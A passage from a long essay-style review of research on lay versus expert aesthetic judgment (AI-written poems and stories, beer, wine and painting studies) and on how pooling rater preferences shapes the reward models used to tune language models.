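The ratings for rhythm fit a difference in taste better than a misreading. Readers can hear a poem's rhythm without knowing who La Rochefoucauld was, and ChatGPT's advantage was largest in rhythm. About 89% of its poems rhymed in every line, compared with 40% of the real ones, and many people like regular verse. However, the ratings for all 14 qualities tended to rise and fall together, so someone annoyed by an obscure poem may have marked down its rhythm too.

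Lasky, the only living poet in the experiments, told the *Washington Post* that it was "beautiful" if people liked an AI's poem better, because they had enjoyed a poem, according to Smithsonian Magazine. This is a good defense of readers who understood both poems, but it is less helpful to readers who would have enjoyed Eliot more with a footnote to explain the poem.

### Davis's criticism

Davis (2024), a computer scientist at New York University, accepts in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* that people preferred the easier poems but objects to the word "indistinguishable" in Porter and Machery's title. Davis found that a simple rule correctly classifies about 88% of ChatGPT's poems and about 88% of the poets'. The rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a poem in four-line stanzas that rhyme AABB or ABAB.

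Davis wrote the rule after studying these poems, so it looks more accurate than it would on new ones. But it correctly classed 85% of the 702 poems in a published anthology as human. The poems were therefore easy to tell apart, and the participants did badly because they had the wrong idea of what ChatGPT's poetry was like. Davis expects people would score very well if they first saw five examples of each kind. That would teach them to recognise ChatGPT's style, though they might still like it.

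Some of Davis's details also weaken the evidence of misreading. Four of the five real Chaucer poems were in Middle English, so a participant who said one of those poems made no sense may have been commenting on the language. One of ChatGPT's five Chaucer imitations was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, and one of its Dickinson imitations began with a whole stanza by Dickinson.

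Readers can also misread by finding sense where there is none. In one of ChatGPT's imitations of Ginsberg, art is a beacon of hope "that helps us to cope and to cope". In an imitation of Dickinson, the speaker watches a bird and feels "the world amass". A reader focused on the rhyme could easily miss how little these lines mean. This may be the more serious kind of misreading for a developer, since tuning on such a reader's labels would train a model to accept empty lines as long as they scan.

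Davis finds the real poems incomparably better but says preferring a "cheery, shallow AI poem may be perfectly reasonable". Most of the chosen poets did not write for a mass audience, and Davis suggests Longfellow, Tennyson, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker might have been more popular with the participants. If so, Porter and Machery mostly measured how people respond to difficulty, which they could have done without an AI.

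The critic I. A. Richards did something similar in *Practical Criticism* (1929), when he gave students poems without naming the poets and asked for their comments. Davis quotes George Orwell's account. Several students praised what Orwell called "completely spurious bombast" by Alfred Noyes, while students responded coldly to a sonnet by John Donne. One student called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins the worst they had ever read, and another wrote only "Pish-posh!" Orwell concluded that many people who love poetry can't tell good from bad. But we can't tell from "Pish-posh!" whether the student understood Hopkins and disliked him or gave up early.

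### Short stories

Readers should be less likely to misread a prose story than Middle English. In *Bot or not*, Sears and Weisberg (2026) had each participant read one story by either a person or ChatGPT. They told half of the readers that the author was human and half that it was ChatGPT, regardless of who wrote it. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026), the 1,682 participants rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were. As with the poems, readers gave higher ratings when they thought the author was human.

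In two further experiments, about 900 people read one story of each kind and did no better than chance at guessing who had written them. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed more accurately, but people who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. Holloway, in *News Summary*, worries that this suggests people immersed in literature tend not to notice real differences. That worry is a little overstated, because the readers rated their own expertise, which is a much weaker standard than a career as an editor or critic. Knowing the habits of chatbots is also a separate skill from judging stories. Davis's rule, for example, identifies ChatGPT's poems without assessing how good they are.

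The engagement ratings are the best evidence of a real taste in these experiments. A reader can be wrong about who wrote a story or what it means, but she is unlikely to be wrong about whether it held her attention. She may still have missed something in a human story that would have made it more engaging. Weisberg's suggestion that AI writing is clearer, more direct and easier to process fits both explanations, since some readers want clarity and others may have overlooked what a human author left unsaid.

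The averages also can't show how many people prefer AI stories, because no one in the rating experiment compared two stories. A 6% gap could mean that most readers like the AI stories slightly more, or that a minority like them much more.

Professional writers can have the same preference. The fantasy novelist Lawrence (2025) posted an informal blind test of very short stories by published authors and by ChatGPT, and the AI stories scored higher on average. When Lawrence asked the authors to try the test, the first to reply got four of five guesses wrong and chose two AI stories as the best. One author is very weak evidence, but a professional novelist probably didn't misread a few hundred words of fantasy.

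### What lay readers and critics respond to

Critics usually prefer human stories, often by a wide margin. Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, tried to explain why studies of AI fiction disagree so much. They began with the hypothesis that readers value different things, and reanalysed five collections of ratings covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. For four of the collections, they report how often readers favoured the AI's work:

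| Human writers | AI models | Readers | Favoured the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary writers of film synopses | A small fine-tuned model | 68 business students | 57.6% |
| Writing students | 12 language models | 10 literature students | 23.0% |
| The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 6 critics, editors and teachers | 13.1% |
| Authors published in *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 7 critics and writers | 2.2% |

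The fifth collection, HANNA, has 1,056 stories that crowdworkers rated. The AI models in all five collections are old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current models would do.

Marco and colleagues measured 17 features of each story that software can calculate from the text. These include sentence length, variety of vocabulary, how similar neighbouring sentences are, how much the emotional tone varies, and how predictable a language model finds the words. They then imagined each reader as adding up the features with personal weights:

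U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₇x₁₇

Here each x is the amount of one feature in a story, each w is how much the reader cares about that feature, and U is how much the reader likes the story. Two readers with different weights can prefer different stories even if neither has misread anything. Suppose one story scores 2 for ease and 0 for variety of themes, and another scores 0 for ease and 3 for variety. A reader who gives ease a weight of 3 and variety a weight of 1 prefers the easy story, 6 to 3. A reader with those weights swapped prefers the varied one, 9 to 2.

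The researchers used a random forest, a more flexible method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, because it predicted readers' choices better than a simple weighted formula. They trained one for each reader and measured how much each feature helped predict that reader's choices. A clustering program then sorted the readers into two groups without using labels for who was an expert.

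Most of the lay readers were in one group and most of the critics in the other, while the literature students were divided between them. The lay group's choices depended more on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, while the critics' depended more on variety of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and emotional tone. Both groups gave similar weight to word predictability.

In the collection where lay readers favoured the AI's synopses, those synopses had longer sentences, more nested clauses and a wider vocabulary than the human ones, but still scored as easier on a readability index based on syllables. The idea that the public likes whatever is simplest therefore seems too crude, at least for prose.

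Neighbouring sentences were less similar in the critics' favourites. Marco and colleagues suggest that critics appreciate less predictable transitions. A lay reader might see such a transition as a mistake, much as some of Porter and Machery's participants thought Eliot made no sense. Or she might follow it and find it tiresome. This method only relates features of the text to readers' choices, so it can't show what the reader understood.

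A more basic problem is that the lay readers and the critics read different stories. The business students compared stories by a small model with stories by ordinary writers, while the critics compared stories by chatbots with stories by Pron or *New Yorker* authors. The critics may have favoured human work more often because it was much better. The division of readers into two groups could also partly reflect the two kinds of story collection, because a feature can help predict a person's choices only if it varies among the stories they read. The comparison also includes only 13 critics. A fairer comparison would have both groups judge the same texts, as researchers later did with MFA-trained and lay readers.

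### Ratings of the same poems and stories

In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2008), James Kaufman, John Baer and colleagues had experts and novices rate the creativity of the same short amateur poems, and the two groups' ratings had a correlation of only 0.22. In *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2009), Kaufman, Baer and Cole reported a correlation of 0.71 for amateur short stories. One group's ratings therefore account for about 5% of the variation in the other's for the poems (0.22 squared) and about 50% for the stories (0.71 squared).

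Cheaper lay raters would therefore be a much worse substitute for experts in poetry than in fiction. The higher agreement on stories also suggests that some of the gap between the business students and the critics in Marco and colleagues' data came from the particular stories they read. But amateur work probably includes some stories that almost anyone can see are weak, and lay raters and experts might agree less about accomplished ones.

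Misreading could explain the difference between poems and stories, because a short poem often leaves more for the reader to work out. The difference could also arise if lay readers shared the experts' taste in stories but not in poems. A correlation can't show which explanation is right, and ratings of creativity don't quite measure what people like.

### Testing what readers understood

Researchers could get closer to an answer by testing whether readers understood the work. After choosing between a plain poem and a difficult one, readers would answer a few simple questions about each, such as who is speaking and what has happened.

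Suppose the results for 100 readers looked like this:

| Readers | Choose the plain poem | Choose the difficult poem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 who misunderstood the difficult poem | 50 | 10 |
| 40 who understood it | 20 | 20 |

The plain poem wins 70–30. If the 60 raters who didn't understand the difficult poem would have voted like the 40 who did once it was explained to them, the result would have been 50–50, so misreading would account for 20 of the plain poem's 70 votes and taste for the other 50. But the 40 probably already read more poetry and may have already liked difficult verse, in which case explaining the poem to the 60 would change fewer votes.

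A better design would explain both poems to a randomly chosen half of the readers and give the other half no explanation, so that any difference in their choices would come from the explanations. An explanation of Eliot's joke about the newspaper might help a reader enjoy the poem, or she might only learn from it that educated people admire the poem. To check, the researchers could attach the same explanation to a copy of the poem with a few lines deliberately made worse. If it raised readers' opinion of that copy just as much, it probably impressed them more than it helped them read.

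## Does training sharpen perception or teach conformity?

A literature course can help a student notice more in a poem or just teach her which poems to praise. Either way, she will probably disagree with lay raters, so we can't tell from the disagreement which kind of training she had.

If training sharpens perception, trained judges should do well in blind tests and give a work about the same score when they unknowingly judge it again. If training teaches conformity, they should rate a wine higher when they see a famous label, and move their scores towards those their colleagues have given.

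If training sharpens perception, trained judges must be able to repeat their verdicts in blind tastings. Repeatable blind verdicts don't prove that it does, though, because a judge who has learned to mark down every sweet wine will also do so consistently without seeing the label.

### Five levels of beer drinker

The largest study of how taste changes with experience uses reviews that people post online. McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs*, collected 15 million ratings of beer, wine, food and films, including 2.9 million from 40,213 users of the website RateBeer. They started from a standard formula for recommending products:

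predicted rating = α + βu + βi + γu·γi

Here α is the overall average, βu is how generously the user rates, βi is how much people generally like the beer, and the last term is how well the beer's features match the user's tastes. McAuley and Leskovec fitted five versions of this formula, one for each level of experience, so a bitter ale could have a low βi among people at level 1 and a high one among people at level 5.

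The program has no data on how experienced each user is, so it infers this by alternating between two steps. It first fits the five formulas using the level currently assigned to each review. It then holds the formulas fixed and moves each user's reviews to the levels whose formulas predict them best, allowing a user's level to rise over time but never fall. It repeats both steps until the levels stop changing.

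Suppose the level-1 formula predicts 3.5 stars for a bitter ale and the level-5 formula predicts 4. If a user gave one such ale 3.5 stars in her first month and a similar one 4 stars two years later, her ratings fit a move from level 1 to level 5. A user whose ratings fell from 4 to 3.5 can't move down, so the predictions for him have a larger error. Some users start at level 5, and others never reach it. The researchers tracked users individually only if they had at least 50 ratings, and treated everyone else as a single combined user.

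An "expert" in this study is therefore someone who rates beer the way reviewers tend to after a long time on the site. McAuley and Leskovec say that "experience" is their interpretation of the levels, and that they are not trying to show that experts rate beer more accurately.

Their main example of an acquired taste is hops, which make beer bitter. Experts gave higher ratings than beginners to almost all strong ales, while beginners gave higher ratings to almost all lagers. For individual beers, the gap reached half a star out of five in either direction. The researchers checked whether beginners gave middling scores to everything, but the two groups did not differ significantly in their average rating or in how widely their ratings varied.

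The two groups mostly differed in degree. Both disliked Bud Light and liked Firestone XV, a strong ale, but experts felt more strongly about each. Across whole styles, beginners rated imperial stouts about 0.83 stars higher than pale lagers, and experts about 0.97 stars higher. If asked to choose between a typical stout and a typical lager, both groups would usually pick the stout.

This differs from the Lisbon wine tasting, where the two groups mostly chose different glasses. The likely reason is that RateBeer's beginners were not really novices. McAuley and Leskovec point out that people who join a beer-rating site probably already know something about beer, and someone who goes on to write 50 reviews presumably liked beer from the start.

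Ratings of the same beer also varied less among experienced users, and their ratings were easier to predict. On RateBeer, the average squared prediction error was 0.494 at level 1 and 0.300 at level 5, but it was highest at level 4, at 0.533. The researchers suggest that drinkers become experts in distinct stages.

Greater agreement could mean either that drinkers' palates had improved or that drinkers had learned what the site's other users think of imperial stout.

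### Learned taste and selected taste

People who dislike a field tend to leave it. McAuley and Leskovec compared users who had stopped reviewing for six months with users who carried on. Both groups started at about the same level, but the ones who left gained experience more slowly, and the difference was visible within their first few reviews.

Departures like these can produce a distinct expert taste even if no individual's taste changes. Suppose 100 people join a beer site and half of them like hops. If 40 of the hop lovers stay and only 10 of the others do, hop lovers go from 50% of the reviewers to 80%. Literature departments and sommelier courses probably filter people in a similar way.

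The five-level model predicted users' latest RateBeer ratings with 18% less error than the standard formula, which assumes fixed tastes. This suggests that individual drinkers change, though some of the improvement could come from sorting people into five types, since the model can leave a user at one level throughout. A cleaner test would compare early and late ratings of the same beers, using only people who stayed on the site.

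Experiments that assign people drinks avoid most of this problem. The people who came to like complex fruit drinks over repeated sessions, for example, hadn't chosen those drinks because they already enjoyed them. So some taste for complexity is learned, at least for fruit drinks. How much of a beer expert's taste is learned the same way is unknown.

The answer affects Levinson's argument that experts' preferences predict what other people could come to enjoy. If experts learned to like bitter beer, a lay drinker has some reason to think she could too, but if they are mainly people who liked it to begin with, their enthusiasm is very weak evidence of what practice would do for her.

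### Scores that other reviewers can see

RateBeer's reviewers know what they are drinking and can see how others rated it. McAuley and Leskovec cite earlier research on how existing ratings influence later ones. A drinker who would have given a stout 3.8 stars may give it 4.1 after seeing that its average is 4.3.

Newcomers also pick up a site's conventions. Wine scores, for example, nominally run from 1 to 100, but reviewers seldom go below 85. McAuley and Leskovec found that experts rate a site's favourite beers higher than newcomers do and its least popular beers lower, as you would expect if the experts had spent years absorbing the site's opinions.

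Part of the pattern may come from how the averages are calculated. On most of the sites, level 5 covers more reviews than any other level, so a beer's average consists largely of experts' ratings. A beer that experts like more than beginners do will therefore tend to have a high average, even if no reviewer copied another.

The pattern was also weaker on BeerAdvocate, another beer site, and absent on CellarTracker, a wine site. A site could test how much reviewers influence one another by hiding a beer's scores from a random half of its users until they had posted their own. If experts in that half still agreed with one another more than beginners did, copying could not fully explain the pattern.

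### Repeated showings of paintings

Unlike beer drinkers, who choose what they drink, people in an experiment can be shown paintings chosen by the experimenter. In 2003 the psychologist James Cutting used this control to test whether mere exposure helps explain why people like famous pictures. He assembled 66 pairs of Impressionist works, each pair by the same artist and on a similar subject, and counted how often each work appeared in books in Cornell University's libraries. When 166 students compared the pairs, they preferred the more widely reproduced picture 59% of the time, although they said they recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures.

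Students who had taken an art history course preferred the widely reproduced pictures exactly as often as students who had not. In a smaller test, 63 children aged six to nine showed no preference for these pictures. Cutting attributed this to the children having seen little art, but they may also have been less able to tell which picture was better.

Publishers may reproduce some pictures more often because they are better, so Cutting also tested whether showing people pictures would change their preferences. At the start of 21 lectures, he showed another class some of the pictures for about two seconds each, without comment. For each of 51 pairs, the class saw the less often reproduced picture four times and the more often reproduced one once. At the end of the course, 116 students chose the more often reproduced picture 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the earlier class. About eight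 seconds of viewing, spread over a term, had apparently wiped out that picture's advantage. The two classes had different students and were two years apart, but the shift went in the same direction in 41 of the 51 pairs.

All of Cutting's pictures were by respected painters. *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?* (Meskin, Moore and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which four philosophers tested whether the same thing would happen with bad art. They used pictures by the American painter Thomas Kinkade, whom critics tend to despise, and lesser-known works by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais that roughly matched Kinkade's in subject and colour.

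*University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), a press release, reports that 57 students saw some paintings more often than others over seven weeks of classes, then rated all 60 images on a 10-point scale. The more often they had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it. Their ratings of Millais did not change significantly.

A second release, the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it more?*, mentions over 100 students, including a control group that saw no paintings beforehand. It quotes one of the researchers as saying that people liked Millais more after exposure. The two accounts are compatible if the 57 were only the students who saw the paintings in class, and if the rise for Millais was small enough to be due to chance. In that case, the experiment found a fall in liking for Kinkade but did not clearly reproduce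 Cutting's rise, even with good paintings. Neither release gives the size of the fall.

Meskin compares a Kinkade painting to a badly made pint of ale, whose faults a drinker may miss at the first sip but not after several. If he is right, the students' perception improved without a teacher or a famous name to follow. But Kinkade's pictures may just be tiring, as very sweet drinks are. The experiment also compared only one disliked painter with one respected one, so differences in brightness or detail could matter as much as artistic value.

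When planning follow-up experiments online, the researchers considered using paintings by Armen Eloyan, which a critic had described as deliberately bad. After a while the paintings grew on them, so they dropped him, reasoning that truly bad paintings should have become less likeable. Choosing paintings this way would undermine any attempt to repeat the study, because an experiment that excludes bad paintings whenever people come to like them can't test whether people come to like bad paintings. The original study avoided this mistake because the researchers chose Kinkade largely based on critics' opinions and their own.

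### From one picture to a whole style

Nanay, in *Perceptual learning, the mere exposure effect and aesthetic antirealism*, makes an objection that applies to both Cutting and Meskin, whose students rated images they had already seen. Someone who comes to like one painting by Alfred Sisley after seeing it four times may feel no differently about his other paintings, whereas a trained judge has to assess work she has never seen.

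Nanay thinks a taste for a style could form in much the same way, though he says no experiments on art had tested this. His example is influential film critics who trained in the 1960s, watching a lot of Antonioni and Bergman. They now admire Béla Tarr and Abbas Kiarostami, whose films have similar compositions. These critics may notice qualities in Tarr's films that younger viewers miss, or they may like his films because they resemble the ones they watched in their youth.

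Böthig and Hayn-Leichsenring (2017), in *Taste in Art*, came close to the test Nanay wanted. People who attended a lecture illustrated with microscope images of dyed tissue (histological stains) later gave higher ratings to some abstract pictures. A lecture on a town's history, without images, had no such effect. Since the tissue images taught nothing about painting, the change in taste can't have come from a better understanding of art.

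A lecture on art history raised the ratings of all the art images presented. This fits poorly with the idea that training sharpens perception, because sharper perception should lower the ratings of some pictures. The lecture seems instead to have increased general goodwill towards art. However, a single lecture provides far less training than a career as a critic, and beginners may need some goodwill before they look closely.

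Long training does not seem to stop people from liking familiar works more. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* compared untrained people, people with some training and experts. On average, participants gave a liking score of 3.4 to works they had seen in an earlier session and 3.2 to new ones. The researchers had expected expertise to alter this effect, but found no reliable difference between the groups. With only 20 people in each group, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

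In one experiment in *When Challenging Art Gets Liked*, inexperienced viewers came to like difficult portraits more when they had to evaluate them repeatedly, but not when they merely became familiar with them. Participants with more art expertise came to like the portraits more through familiarity alone. This result was unexpected, and the paper suggests that people who know about art may evaluate the portraits without being asked to. The experiment is some of the better evidence that training builds a skill, although it shows only that people liked the portraits more, not that they saw more in them.

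*Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* (2026) cites several studies in which people's ratings fell steadily as they judged the same images repeatedly. Difficult portraits may reward a second look where many other images don't.

### Artists, children and animals

In 2011, Angelina Hawley-Dolan and Ellen Winner tested the familiar joke that a child could paint abstract art. They showed students pairs of images, one by an abstract expressionist and the other by a child or an animal, and asked which they liked more and which was the better work. Some pairs had no labels. Others had labels such as "artist" and "child", which were sometimes reversed.

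Both art students and other students favoured the artists' work, even when the labels were reversed. This counts against the view that people admire abstract art only because they were told an artist made it, and against the view that only trained people can see the difference. The art students liked the artists' work more often than the other students did, but the two groups did not differ in which works they judged better.

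Training was therefore associated more with what students enjoyed than with what they could recognise as good. A developer might get similar labels from both groups by asking "Which is better?" and different ones by asking "Which do you like more?" This may not hold for closer comparisons, since telling a painter's work from an ape's is much easier than ranking two good painters. Art students also have less expertise than critics.

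Students who disregard a false label may still respond to other information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetics and Cognitive Science* describes a 2004 experiment in which people tended to judge a picture better if they were told it had taken longer to paint. The effect was just as strong among self-described experts as among everyone else.

### Wine judges and the same bottle

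In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition*, Robert Hodgson (2008) tested wine judges more directly, by giving them the same wine three times. The study covered 65 to 70 judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four received 30 wines, including three glasses poured from the same bottle.

About 10% of the judges kept their scores for the repeated wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave it scores ranging from Bronze to Gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than those they liked, perhaps because an obvious fault is easier to recognise again than a subtle merit.

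A year later, Hodgson (2009) proposed in *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?* that an expert should score at least 0.7 on weighted kappa, which treats a near miss as less serious than a large disagreement. Fewer than 30% of the judges in his own study and another from 2008 would have passed. That share depends on the threshold, but a judge who fails it is not giving very dependable labels.

Wine competitions do not agree on which wines deserve medals. *Are wine competitions reliable?* (Goode, 2009) quotes a study of over 4,000 wines in 13 American competitions. Of the 2,440 wines that were entered in more than three competitions, 47% won Gold in at least one, but 84% of those Gold winners received no award in another. Chance could produce the 47%. If every wine were entered in five competitions and each gave Gold to a random 12% of entries, about 47% of the wines would win at least one.

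These results weaken the claim that competition judges have sharp, dependable palates, but they don't support the conformity view either, because judges who had all learned the same rules would be more consistent. The main problem seems to be noise. Tasting 30 wines in a row is also tiring, and the same judges might do better with six.

Hodgson did not test novices, so his results can't show that training makes no difference. Lay raters are inconsistent too, as Abe and colleagues found when they had people rate photographs twice.

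Averaging many judges' scores can be useful even when each judge is inconsistent. Suppose a quarter of the variation in one judge's scores comes from the wine and the rest is random. The wine would then account for 57% of the variation in the average of four judges, and 87% in the average of twenty. This may explain how Goldstein's trained volunteers showed a slight preference for expensive wine in blind tastings, even if few of them could have repeated their own scores. But averaging only helps if the judges share an underlying opinion.

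### Different answers for different fields

The evidence suggests that trained wine judges are more reliable at rejecting poor wines than at ranking good ones. They are consistent about wines they dislike, much as Contra's designers agree about technical faults. A single judge's Gold medal is weak evidence of a wine's quality, so a developer who used such judges would need several labels for each comparison.

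Beer reviewers' tastes converge with experience, but the reviews can't show whether this is because their palates improve, because they copy other reviewers, or because people who never liked bitter beer stop reviewing. Beginners and experts mostly favour the same styles, so the choice between the two groups matters less for beer than it did in Lisbon.

Exposure to paintings clearly affects how much people like them, and training in art doesn't obviously prevent this. Yet people with no training can distinguish an abstract painter's work from a child's, so their judgments can't consist only of familiarity and reputation. When a critic admires a new painting in a familiar style, nobody has shown how much of that admiration comes from what the critic sees in the painting and how much from familiarity and reputation.

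None of these experiments tested readers of fiction, and there are reasons to expect a different result. Literary judges may be more consistent than wine judges because they can go back to a sentence and quote it, whereas a sip of wine is soon gone. But they may also be more prone to conformity, because creative-writing courses teach explicit rules about good prose, and a reader can recognise prose that follows them even without knowing who wrote it.

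Researchers could give trained readers the same pairs of stories twice, several months apart, and tell them on one occasion that the weaker story had won a prize. Readers who gave the same verdict both times would show they were neither guessing nor deferring to prizes. The pairs should also include competent stories that break the rules the readers learned, because agreement among readers with MFAs (graduate degrees in creative writing) could otherwise come as much from their courses as from the stories.

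## What happens to a minority judgment when labels are pooled?

Even trained readers who pass such tests may have little effect on a model when developers pool everyone's labels, because each trained reader's judgment is only one among many.

Suppose lay raters make up 80% of the pool and trained judges the other 20%. They all compare an easy poem, A, with a difficult one, B. Lay raters choose A 70% of the time, and trained judges choose it 10% of the time. The share of all labels that favour A is:

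0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.58

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 58–42 split in favor of poem A gives a score gap of ln(0.58/0.42), or about 0.32. Suppose the model wrote poems A and B equally often before tuning, and tuning multiplies each poem's probability by exp(r/0.1), where r is its score (the earlier tuning rule with β at 10). The tuned model then writes A about 25 times as often as B.

Before tuning, everyone had a 50% chance of getting the poem they would have chosen. After tuning, the chance was 68% for a lay rater and 13% for a trained judge.

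The trained judges can't fix this by agreeing more. Even if every one of them chose B, A would still get 56% of the labels. They need a larger share of the pool. If that share is t, the share of labels favouring A is 0.7 − 0.6t, which falls below one half only when t is more than one third.

| Trained judges in the pool | Labels favouring A | What the tuned model writes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 64% | A 315 times as often as B |
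| 20% | 58% | A 25 times as often as B |
| 30% | 52% | A 2.2 times as often as B |
| 40% | 46% | B 5 times as often as A |
| 50% | 40% | B 58 times as often as A |

Raising the share of trained judges from 30% to 40% switches the model's usual output from A to B, although no rater's preference has changed. At 40%, lay raters are still most of the pool and still mostly choose A, but the model writes B 83% of the time, so its output now mostly goes against their preference instead of the trained judges'.

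Lay raters who like the difficult poem are also outvoted in the original pool. Of every 100 labels, 42 favour B, and 24 of those come from these lay raters.

Some developers collect several labels for each pair and keep only the majority verdict, which makes the imbalance worse. If five raters drawn at random from the original pool vote on each pair like this one, A wins the majority about 65% of the time, and the tuned model writes A over 400 times as often as B. *Hidden Consensus* (2026), a paper on what pooled labels measure, cites work by Prabhakaran and colleagues (2021) showing that majority voting can under-represent some social groups.

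### Differences the reward model cannot see

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) provides the general theory. It uses "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. A rater's training and the standard they were told to apply are both hidden context.

Hidden context is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if it adds independent noise with the same distribution to each output's value, the learned scores still rank outputs by their average value. Acquired tastes break this condition because the disagreement depends on the poem. A rater's training helps predict her response to Eliot much more than her response to a limerick.

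More generally, they prove that the reward model ranks outputs by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average win rate against all the others. The proof assumes unlimited labels and equal numbers of comparisons for every pair. With two poems, the Borda count is just majority rule. With three, the ranking of A and B can depend on the third poem. Suppose the developer adds C, a botched copy of B:

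| Poem | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (easy) | – | 58% | 64% | 61% |
| B (difficult) | 42% | – | 83% | 62.5% |
| C (botched copy of B) | 36% | 17% | – | 26.5% |

Readers who dislike difficult verse choose A over both B and C, while nearly everyone can see that B is better than C. B now ranks first, even though 58% of raters still choose A over B. The developer's choice of other poems can therefore determine whether a minority's favourite wins.

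This also gives raters a reason to lie. Someone who wants A to come first can claim to prefer C to B. If raters switched four of every hundred B–C labels from B to C, A would rank first again.

A label also doesn't record how much the rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Their labels teach the chatbot to mention the grants less, which saves the majority a minor annoyance but may leave poorer students without the information they need to afford college. The researchers prove that when context such as family income is hidden, even unlimited comparison data can't always reveal which output has the highest average value.

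With the two poems, too, the 58% might barely prefer A while the 42% love B, and the labels would look the same if the strengths were reversed. But the trained judges may not care more than anyone else, so this isn't necessarily an argument for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving extra weight to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Developers can at least detect that a pool mixes different standards. Researchers trained reward models that give each output a range of scores instead of one, using an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores when the model was trained only on the helpfulness labels, and 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness labels. The figure fell to 53% when the model was trained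 on both, although it was given no information that there were two standards.

They then scored each response by the bottom of its range. An ordinary reward model preferred a harmful response to a safe one on 25% of prompts designed to trick it, and scoring this way with another version of the method cut that to 13%. Such caution makes sense for safety but would backfire with poetry, because raters disagree most about difficult poems and a rule that penalises disagreement would lower those poems' scores even further.

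### A shared liking for typical text

Pooling would matter less if the raters had the same taste, but they could also share a bias. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to prefer familiar, predictable text, and call this typicality bias. To measure how typical a text is, they calculate how probable it is according to a base model, a language model that has had no preference tuning. They then split the reward into two parts, leaving aside noise:

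reward = true value + α × log(probability under the base model)

If α is above zero, raters favour typical text even when it is no better. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from 6,874 pairs of responses in HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The responses in each pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. When one response was more typical by one standard deviation, its odds of getting the higher helpfulness rating were 1.42 to 1.47 times as high, depending on the base model. It would therefore get the higher rating about 59% of the time, a slight edge similar to the easy poem's.

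Tuning amplifies this edge as well. When the score r in the tuning rule includes α times the log of the old probability, the result for equally good texts is:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + αβ)

With α at 0.1 and β at 10, the exponent is 2, so a poem that the base model wrote four times as often as an equally good one would appear 16 times as often after tuning. More labels would not correct this, because a reward model that predicts raters perfectly also reproduces their bias, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out.

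The association between typical text and high ratings is well supported, but calling it a bias is harder to justify. The researchers matched the responses for correctness but not for clarity, and a typical response may be more helpful because it is easier to follow. In a second check across four datasets, five base models gave the preferred response the higher probability between 52% and 62% of the time. That could also happen if base models tend to assign higher probability to good writing. In addition, one of the datasets was labelled by GPT-4, not people. The estimates of α use the average probability per token (a word or part of a word), while the tuning formula uses the probability of the whole text, so developers can't use the measured α directly in the formula.

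This research did not compare lay raters with trained judges. If trained judges have the same bias, hiring more of them won't remove it. In Marco and colleagues' collections of stories, word predictability mattered about equally to both groups' choices, though that doesn't show whether both groups liked predictable words.

Tuned models can often still write less typical text. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that told the same joke about a "mugged" coffee five times in a row. When they asked for five jokes with a probability for each, they got five different ones. For poems, this kind of request raised the average score on a measure of variety from 11.4 to 21.9, with almost no change in quality as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The measure reflects only how much the poems differ, so a trained judge might not like the more varied poems any better.

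### Predicting trained judges' choices

If pooling lets lay preferences outweigh those of trained judges, existing reward models should predict the judges' preferences poorly, and several tests have found that they do. But none of these tests showed the same work to lay raters, so a low score could equally come from a weak model or from material unlike its training data.

For *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) recruited ten professional designers, in two panels of five, to rank posters, logos, flyers and other designs made by four image models on nine criteria, such as colour harmony and typography. They then tested nine existing systems on pairs of these designs. Three were scorers trained on people's judgments of images, including a version of the LAION aesthetics predictor, and six were general models that process both text and images. The systems picked the design that most of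 the panel preferred between 49.9% of the time, for the LAION predictor, and 54.3%, for the best system. Guessing would give 50%.

The paper compares these results with a ceiling of 74%, which it describes as one designer's agreement with the majority of the other four. This ceiling is too high because the calculation includes each designer's own vote in the majority. Five people tossing coins would score 69% on the same measure. By the paper's vote counts, one designer matches the majority of the other four only about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. The existing systems are still worse than a designer, but by roughly 6 to 10 points instead of 20 or more.

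Unfamiliar material probably explains part of that gap, because a scorer learns little about lettering and layout from people's ratings of photo-like images. The six general models also tended to favor a position, which changing the raters wouldn't fix. When the researchers swapped the two images, the models chose the same position, such as "the first image", in 44% to 87% of pairs. When a model's choice did not depend on the order, it agreed with the designers 55% to 66% of the time.

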